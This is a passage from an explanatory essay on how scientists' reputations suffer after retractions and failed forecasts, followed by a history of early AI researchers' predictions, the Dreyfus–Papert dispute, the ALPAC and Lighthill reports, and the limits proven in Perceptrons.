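Published errors are better documented than most warnings. The clearest cases are retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) asked whether a retraction also harms the author's earlier, unretracted papers. They took 667 retracted papers from the Web of Science, a large citation database, leaving out authors with more than one retraction. This gave them 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors. They compared each one with papers from the same field and year that had been cited at almost the same rate until the retraction.

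When someone other than the authors reported the problem, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent relative to the comparison papers. The loss was 4.7 per cent in the first two years and 12.5 per cent after five years or more. It affected papers published up to a decade before the retraction, and papers linked to the retracted one only through a chain of three or four self-citations. Other scientists therefore thought less of the person, or at least were less willing to cite him, rather than just avoiding work that depended on the withdrawn result.

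Each earlier paper lost only about 0.09 citations a year, but authors had about 26 of them on average. Together these lost 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 lost by the retracted paper. After five years the combined loss was 5.4.

When authors had reported the error themselves, as they had in only 22 per cent of the retractions, Lu and colleagues found no significant loss of citations to their earlier work. The retracted papers lost about 86 per cent of their citations after five years, as much as other retracted papers did, so colleagues noticed the retraction but did not hold it against the authors. This is encouraging for an honest scientist who finds a mistake. But authors choose whether to report themselves, and the errors of those who do are probably more innocent, so the result doesn't show that someone who had invented data could save his reputation by confessing.

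Other researchers have separated misconduct from honest error more directly. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, in *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), found that scientists with a retraction lost about 10 per cent of the citations to their earlier work, relative to similar scientists without one. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* also cites a penalty of 10 per cent, and 20 per cent where the retraction involved misconduct. It also describes authors with many retractions who were among the most cited in their fields over their whole careers. Only a minority of them were still among the most cited in the latest year.

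An official finding of fraud seems to do much more damage. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* counted the papers of 44 faculty members before and after the US Office of Research Integrity named them in a misconduct report. Most published far less afterward. Some of that drop must come from lost jobs and grants, which citation counts don't measure.

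*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 scholars accused of scientific misconduct and detected no significant fall in their citations over three years. With so few scholars, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two citations per paper per year to a small gain. They therefore do not contradict Lu's study, where the average loss was less than a tenth of one citation. The accused scholars did publish significantly less afterwards than comparable colleagues.

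Maimone and colleagues also asked 240 academics whom they would cite. Respondents said they would be more likely to cite someone accused of sexual harassment than someone accused of fabricating data. In the citation records, however, the drop in citations was clearer for scholars accused of sexual misconduct. Academics may misjudge their own behaviour or prefer not to admit to it, and either would be a reason to treat the hypothetical choices in *Crying wolf* with caution.

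One retraction rarely ends a successful career. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* reports that 2.8 per cent of the most-cited American scientists by career had at least one retracted paper, as did 3.1 per cent of those most cited in a single recent year. One might expect the second figure to be lower if a retraction usually destroyed a scientist's standing. The comparison is rough, though, because the two lists contain different people and retractions have become more common.

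Most wrong results never lead to a retraction. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared over 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others and found that retraction cut a paper's own citations by about 60 per cent. A failed replication, in which other scientists repeat a study and get a different result, has a much weaker effect, if any. An expert who makes an ordinary, honest mistake therefore probably loses less than any of these retraction figures suggest. OPERA's physicists, who announced their anomaly as a puzzle and then corrected it, were more like researchers who report their own errors than those whose errors are exposed by others.

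### Eminent authors and their junior colleagues

A good reputation might protect a scientist after a failure, or it might make the failure more damaging. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) develops a model in which failure is especially informative about an adviser with a high reputation, so the best-regarded advisers are the most reluctant to recommend anything risky. The relationship can reverse if that assumption doesn't hold, so the theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

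Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists lost proportionally more citations than less distinguished ones after retractions involving fraud or misconduct. They found no such difference after retractions for honest mistakes.

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), a study of teams that shares an author, Jin, with *The Retraction Penalty*, found a seemingly different pattern. When a team retracted a paper, its eminent members lost very few citations to their earlier work. The less eminent members lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

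An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without favouritism. Suppose readers think there is a 2 per cent chance that a famous professor is careless and a 10 per cent chance that her unknown student is. They then learn that exactly one of the two was careless. The odds that it was the student are 0.10 × 0.98 to 0.02 × 0.90, a probability of 84 per cent. If the student had written the paper with another unknown student, the probability would have been 50 per cent. The professor may have helped to get the paper published, but having her as a co-author also makes readers more likely to blame the student.

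The two findings are compatible because outsiders usually don't know who in a team made the mistake, and they give the benefit of the doubt to the person they already trust. An eminent scientist loses this benefit when an investigation names her. Working on a controversial claim with a well-known professor may therefore be riskier for a junior researcher than it looks. The professor's name probably helps while the work is going well, as Vernon Smith's name did in the reviewing experiment, but the junior researcher may get most of the blame if it fails.

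### Damage to neighbouring research, and who enters a field

Researchers who had no part in a retracted paper can also lose citations and funding. In *Retractions* (2015), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues examined more than 1,100 retractions and identified earlier papers on closely related subjects. Citations to these related papers fell by 5 to 10 per cent relative to comparable papers elsewhere, and the decline lasted. The affected areas also attracted fewer new papers and less public funding. The damage was greater when the retraction involved misconduct.

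Scientists might have avoided these areas for fear of what colleagues would think, much like a mild version of Price's reputation trap. They might also have sensibly concluded, after learning that one result was false, that the area had weaker foundations than they had thought. Azoulay and colleagues thought their evidence fitted the first explanation, but they could not rule out the second. The greater damage after misconduct could fit either explanation, because an invented result may have misled a field for longer than a mistaken one.

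Scientists may also stay out of a field because someone dominates it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research, comparing their subfields with similar ones whose leaders were still alive. After a leader died, former collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the leader published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

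So some good ideas were available to these subfields before the death, but the people who had them stayed away. Few of the dead scientists had been journal editors or members of grant panels, so most could not have kept newcomers out by rejecting their work directly. The researchers suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in her own field. Fear for their reputations may have contributed, but they might equally have thought that there was little left to discover or that they couldn't compete with such a productive laboratory. The newcomers were also conventionally trained life scientists, unlike, for example, an engineer working alone on a cold fusion reactor. The study is better evidence of how readily scientists move into a neighbouring subfield than of how they would receive a heterodox claim.

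### Forecasters who are wrong and keep their audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's evidence on forecasters points in the opposite direction from the retraction studies. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Their forecasts were less accurate on average than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others.

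When their predictions failed, many of the experts Tetlock studied did not accept that they had been wrong. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it still would. Others said that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it. Any of these arguments can be true in a particular case, though saying that the event is still coming is reasonable only if the expert gave no date. Tetlock noticed that experts used such arguments far more readily about their failures than about their successes, and few said that a correct prediction had nearly turned out wrong.

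Tetlock's evidence that these people suffered little for their failures is indirect. He did not follow their careers to measure how much each failure harmed them, but inaccurate experts could hardly have stayed so prominent if audiences had consistently punished their errors. Some may still have lost standing among colleagues, but colleagues don't decide whom a television producer invites.

The contrast with retractions is less surprising given how people find out about errors. *How online misinformation works* (2025), which is about the reputations of people who share information, points out that a violation can harm a reputation only if others detect it. A retraction is a dated public notice that names the authors, and the journal attaches it to the paper permanently. A forecast that "instability will probably increase" has no date on which it fails, and hardly anyone goes back to check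 it. The most damaging retractions also involve misconduct, which gives colleagues a reason to distrust everything else the person has published. A wrong forecast about the Soviet Union is only weak evidence that a scholar's archival research is unreliable.

Scientists decide whom to cite and hire partly by asking whose results they can build on, while a television audience mostly wants a clear and interesting opinion. A confident forecaster can provide one immediately, whatever happens later. As in Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasting contest, he gains attention if he is right and loses little if he is wrong.

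The participants in *Crying wolf* expected a penalty somewhere in between. Their warnings were public, specific and expensive to act on, so people would notice if nothing happened, but nobody had behaved dishonestly. Researchers have followed careers after retractions but not after failed warnings, so no study yet shows how much a failed warning harms an academic. The experts' fear could be accurate, or it could be exaggerated because colleagues would soon forget the failure. Even if the forecaster escapes blame, a failed forecast may harm others. Papers close to a retracted one lose citations although their authors did nothing wrong. Similarly, a field can lose money and students after its best-known members make extravagant promises, as critics and historians have often said of artificial intelligence.

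## The historical record: what AI researchers predicted from 1956 to 1973

People who say AI's early leaders harmed their field with extravagant promises rely largely on a few often-quoted forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated these forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and read many of the original sources. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what some of the best-known predictions meant.

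### One summer at Dartmouth

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal requested support for ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. It started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

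In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote that they thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of the problems they listed. That was ambitious, but they did not promise a machine as intelligent as a person by any date. They also admitted that their idea about language was imprecise and that artificial neurons needed more theoretical work. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, an official at the Rockefeller Foundation was still unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. In 2006 McCarthy recalled that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

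In the proposal, McCarthy and his co-authors conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines. This belief may help explain the later optimism, since someone who held it could hope that a good idea would bring rapid progress at any time. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

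### Simon's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs.

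Extracts from Simon's talk in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show why he was so confident. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. Other researchers had programs that designed small electric motors, composed music or played checkers fairly well. Simon warned his audience that successful programs were "still very few". But he also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", though he gave no date.

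The chess deadline passed in November 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match until 1997. It is harder to judge whether a theorem is important or whether the right critics have admired a piece of music.

Some people who knew about chess doubted the forecast from the start. In a recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one man says he had seen the articles on Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and laughed at the prediction. He dates the talk to 1956 and calls it Simon's inaugural address as the society's president, but the published version places it at the 1957 banquet, so he may not remember his own reaction accurately either.

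Simon never disowned the predictions. When Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed them by email, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His defence has some merit for chess, since sceptics had doubted that a machine would ever be champion, but he had forecast that it would happen within ten years. Some of the political experts Tetlock studied defended their failed forecasts similarly, by saying that the event was still coming.

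### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon's examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some loosely defined problem solving and face-to-face services.

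However, a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that someone else does better. Suppose a machine can type 100 pages or dig two trenches in a day, and a man can type ten pages or dig one trench. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 pages of typing for each trench it digs, while he gives up only ten, so it makes sense for him to dig. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. The passage shows that he was not forecasting mass unemployment, but it does little to weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong in 1980. Muehlhauser's doubt is more persuasive on another point, which is that Simon may have imagined many machines that each did one kind of work. That would be less of an achievement than a single machine with general intelligence.

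### Good's dates and Minsky's generation

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges and probabilities. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected such a machine to design a better one, causing an "explosion" after which people would no longer need to work. In 1962 he put this at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

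In 1965 Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 15 years later in the space of 11 years, so he now expected a longer wait than when he started. The four forecasts overlap so much that a critic who listed them separately would largely be counting one mistake several times.

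In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon, 1957: computer is world chess champion | November 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
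| Simon, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | November 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1957: critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | November 1967 | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
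| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass human intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Not by Minsky's death, but he said only "may" |
| Good, 1962: explosion in machine intelligence | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1992 to 1997, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | Missed |
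| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

All the missed dates were too early. If these men had merely been uncertain, some should have been too late. They shared some reasons for optimism with other early researchers. According to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. On that assumption, a program that played legal chess was a first step towards a general mind.

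### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is that "in from three to eight years", so by 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The quotation comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in Life magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford.

Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, and in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". He had a motive to disown the prediction once it had failed, but the rebuttal came well before the deadline. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described seeing things he had never seen.

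The article also contains errors. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These errors make him an unreliable source for the sentence about three to eight years, though they don't prove that he invented it.

Minsky's account of what he did believe is also uncertain. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that building an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no such remark by McCarthy before 1977, and no endorsement of it by Minsky before 1981. It is probably best to judge Minsky on what he published in 1967 and leave out the Life quotation.

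### Cautious voices and a divided field

Claude Shannon helped write the Dartmouth proposal, but was much more cautious about what would follow. As the founder of information theory, he probably had a stronger reputation than Simon or Minsky in the early 1960s. At a 1961 panel discussion, he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in problem-solving programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

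In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

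At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, had to judge claims from outside his own field. He first said he was not an expert on computers, then described what he saw as their limits. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false because he was thinking only of existing machines. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered in detail. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Even an outsider who could not program could see that Minsky would never lose the bet, because it had no deadline.

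The earliest known survey of such expectations dates from 1972. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, and asked when there would be computing systems with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Expected date | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Within 20 years | 27 per cent |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32 per cent |
| After more than 50 years | 42 per cent |

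The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. They correspond to about 18, 21 and 28 people, so the largest group was also the most cautious. The researchers don't seem to have asked how confident anyone was, and someone who chose "more than 50 years" might have meant 60 years or 600. By 1972 people in the field had also had time to learn from disappointments such as the missed chess deadline, so the survey can't show what the respondents would have said in 1960. It does show that the optimists had not persuaded everyone.

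### What Hubert Dreyfus argued

AI researchers also had to decide whether to take an outsider seriously. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose brother Stuart worked for RAND, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) says that RAND recruited Hubert through this connection to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND thought he was hiring an impartial critic and was surprised by the report. Armer delayed it but eventually decided that disliking its conclusion did not justify withholding it.

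*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with the field's track record. Dreyfus thought that game playing, problem solving and translation had each gone from quick early success to unexpected difficulty, and that pattern recognition had been hard from the beginning. In chess, one program beat a beginner on a reduced board in 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote a program for the full board, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and one of its pioneers now considered the outlook "grim" for anyone hoping for high-quality automatic translation. In 1960 the builder of a geometry program had written that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing this by 1963.

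A record like this can show that researchers were too optimistic, but it can't show why, so Dreyfus offered an explanation. He argued that people process information in three ways that the programs of the time could not:

- They use what he called *fringe consciousness*. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then works through the possible moves one by one. The programs could only do the second part.
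- They distinguish what is essential to a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs, but they had first sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus thought that this sorting was the part that needed insight.
- They tolerate ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which in turn depends on the meanings of the other words. People leave all of these a little vague and settle only what they need to. A program that had to fix every meaning before it could fix any of them would go round in circles.

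Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by whether they required these abilities. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses or checkers. He believed they could handle complex formal tasks such as chess only to a small extent, and could not handle everyday activities such as understanding ordinary language. He compared researchers who expected to progress smoothly from easy tasks to hard ones to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He recommended combining computers with people, as Licklider had, and in the long run developing machines of an entirely different kind.

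### How AI researchers answered

Brey writes that Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously. The most detailed reply was a long draft memo by Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert complained that a philosopher was importing metaphysics into engineering, and called Dreyfus incompetent and irresponsible. He also checked what Dreyfus had written and found real mistakes, so his objection was not only to who had made the claims.

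Dreyfus had put checkers among the simple tasks, arguing that a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". If each position allows only five moves, which Papert considered a reasonable guess, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million a second would need three years to choose one move. Checkers programs, like chess programs, therefore had to leave most possibilities unexplored, which weakened Dreyfus's distinction between the two games.

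Papert also objected that most of the programs in the report came from an anthology published in 1963, so a field less than 15 years old was bound to look stagnant. Some of the early failures were probably due to programming errors. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. He had held machines to a superhuman standard too, for instance when he complained that a program for betting on horses might overlook a horse's allergy to goldenrod, which most human gamblers would also overlook.

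Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game alongside his sentence, he protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction. That was fair, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves called the earlier programs mediocre in 1963. But he had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that computers were near their limit, and Greenblatt's program counted against that. The program still didn't fulfil Simon's prediction. Two months after Simon's deadline, the best Papert could say of it was that it played creditable tournament chess.

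Dreyfus's manner made it harder for researchers to consider his argument calmly. He compared them to alchemists and accused Simon of giving the impression that the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert devoted a whole chapter to defending Simon and others against what he considered charges of dishonesty. He showed, for example, that Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, where Wiener said the programs could go very wrong and "commit absurdities". Misquotations like this gave readers a reason to distrust Dreyfus even on claims they could not check, though they had no bearing on whether a program could understand a sentence without first settling the meaning of every word.

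Papert said he cared only about how badly Dreyfus argued, not about what he concluded. He also thought many people praised the report because they liked its conclusion. This may well be true, but in his memo, at least, Papert did much more to expose particular errors than to answer the general worry about context.

### What later readers made of him

Historians of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Before reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser had come across some accounts that called him a badly informed critic whom researchers rightly ignored, and others that said he was right about many things but overstated some of them and was needlessly rude. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the report "famously combative" in *AI prediction case study 2*. Muehlhauser admits that he leaned towards the unfavourable accounts because he expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation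 on Heidegger. When he read the report, he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that researchers had mostly failed to respond, and that those who did often misrepresented its arguments.

Muehlhauser acknowledges that he knew how the next fifty years had turned out, so he could hardly help being impressed by the parts that proved right. He adds that in 1965 he might not have bothered to read a philosopher's attack on eminent computer scientists. Or he might have found it convincing but decided that it must contain a technical mistake he couldn't see, because the experts were unimpressed. That second reaction would have been reasonable, because an outsider has good grounds to suspect a flaw in an argument that specialists have rejected, and Papert showed that this one had several.

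Muehlhauser is too generous on one point, which is his claim that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, which followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus wrote that machines able to handle everyday activities "could not be digital computers", and suggested that the only existing model for them was the human brain. That was wrong. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose and recognise faces, although they do it by learning from huge numbers of examples, unlike the programs he criticised. Deep Blue also beat Kasparov largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, a method Dreyfus thought could never be enough on its own. He was right about the next couple of decades and about what was missing from the programs he examined, but Papert's question about a machine with a million times the capacity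 was a better guide to what came later.

Readers would have missed the useful half of Dreyfus's report if they judged him only by his discipline or manners, and accepted the other half too if they trusted him because his forecast of trouble came true. Reading him carefully took time, but perhaps a reasonable amount. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimism of the 1960s if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

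### How far the usual story survives

Simon and Minsky were badly overconfident. Their forecasts were wrong by decades, and McCarthy may have shared their optimism. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were among the most eminent people in AI, so outsiders had good reason to treat their views as representative of the field.

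There is much less evidence that most of their colleagues agreed with them. The great majority of early AI publications give no timetable for human-level AI, and a later collection of published forecasts contains only five made before 1971 by the first AI scientists. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to write about it, so the published forecasts came from those keenest to make them. The silence of the rest doesn't show that they were sceptical, however, and more than a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 1972 still expected human-level systems by 1992.

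## The historical record: the AI winters and the lessons researchers drew

Machine translation was the first part of AI to get a bad reputation, in large part because of John Pierce, the Bell Labs director whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to win over in 1961. In 1964 he became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had formed to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. These agencies had been funding research on machine translation, mainly from Russian, for about a decade.

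### How machine translation became embarrassing

In *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce's ALPAC committee defined machine translation as producing a useful English text from a foreign one without a human translator or editor. Nobody had done this with general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. It printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a test with physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

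The committee also doubted that the agencies needed such programs. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Even a program that worked well would have been worth little to these agencies, so they had less reason to pay for a small chance of getting one.

Earlier hopes came partly from a 1954 demonstration, in which a program from Georgetown University and IBM produced readable English from simple, specially chosen sentences. The committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging" and pointed out that they were easier to read than the output of 1964. In *ALPAC*, a history of the affair, Hutchins (1996) calls this comparison a major flaw, because the demonstration program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later programs had to handle unprepared text.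 The comparison was a poor measure of ten years' progress, but it helps explain why sponsors had expected so much more.

Pierce and his colleagues thought it wise to continue research on language "in the name of science", and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The committee estimated that machine translation and related subjects had received about $20 million over ten years, so his figure was above the yearly average. Hutchins thinks the true total for machine translation was nearer $12 or $13 million. The Academy printed Pierce's recommendation in a covering letter because its officials feared that people who read only the main text would stop funding computational linguistics too.

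Most people remembered only the bad news in ALPAC's findings. Nelson (1967) reported in the journal Science that "the bloom is now off the rose", and *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, another article about the findings, called the field's future uncertain after so much bad publicity. According to Hutchins, ALPAC ended substantial American funding for about 20 years, and for a long time an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful" and something to keep quiet about. This closely resembles Price's reputation trap. As late as 1984, researchers held a conference session on whether their field might suffer another ALPAC.

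However, Hutchins was looking back after thirty years, and he warns against exaggerating the committee's influence. Projects at Harvard and the universities of Michigan and Washington had ended before it reported, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Two committee members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation themselves and become disillusioned with it. So some specialists had already lost confidence, and the committee spread their verdict to people who had never read any machine output.

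### Lighthill's two months

The most famous verdict on AI as a whole came from an outsider. By the late 1960s Edinburgh was a centre of British AI research, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts, and the Science Research Council was receiving more and more funding applications. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an independent opinion. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) gave a "highly personal view" of how the subject looked to a lay person after two months. He had read the literature and consulted about 50 people, including Minsky and McCarthy. Collins and Evans would probably credit him with referred expertise, since he had long research experience in other mathematical fields but had contributed nothing to AI.

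Lighthill divided AI into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable, though disappointing, results in automation and in brain research. He thought the robot work was failing, and that without it there was little reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in possible sequences of steps that Papert had calculated for checkers. Programmers could avoid searching every sequence only by supplying a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. Lighthill concluded that solving one narrow problem did not bring researchers much closer to a machine that could solve problems in general.

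Lighthill also judged the field by its track record. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that all-purpose intelligence on a human scale might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these. Goldman recommends this kind of check to novices, and it needed no technical knowledge. Lighthill had weaker support for his speculation that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which he admitted was highly uncertain.

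The council published the survey (Lighthill, 1973) with comments from other scientists. N. S. Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that a researcher's unconscious motives had nothing to do with the value of his work. He said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were looking for general ways to express the knowledge needed to avoid it. In his view, Lighthill's "bridge" was the basic research that had produced most of AI's important ideas, including programming languages that people in the other areas used. He also said that AI's failure to live up to "some of the wilder forecasts" did not affect the merit of what researchers had achieved.

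But Sutherland admitted that he was not an expert in basic AI either, and thought Britain was doing little first-class work in the field. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill and denied that several of the programming ideas Sutherland praised had come from AI. Yet he defended machine translation, which he thought had failed as a technology but had taught researchers a good deal about language.

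Sutherland was right that a failed forecast does not make a working program any worse. But the council had to decide what to fund next, and when applicants ask for money based on what they expect to achieve, it is fair to look at how similar expectations have turned out. Lighthill's overall judgement also proved fairly accurate. He reported that most people who had studied the matter thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and none appeared. He was less reliable on details. He wrote that recognition of handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s.

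Lighthill expected continued failure to cause a "progressive loss of prestige", and then a loss of funding. His own report helped bring this about. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. This makes it hard to separate Lighthill's prediction of the decline from his part in causing it.

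### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, fell out of favour at about the same time. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that simple networks had serious limits. Russell and Norvig write in their standard textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, that funding for the subject then "dwindled to almost nothing".

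A small example shows what sort of limit this was. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, must then satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs at 0 it stays off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input at 1 it switches on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
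- With only the second input at 1 it switches on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both inputs at 1 it stays off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

If each weight is greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum cannot also be *t* or less. Therefore, no amount of training can give the perceptron weights that work.

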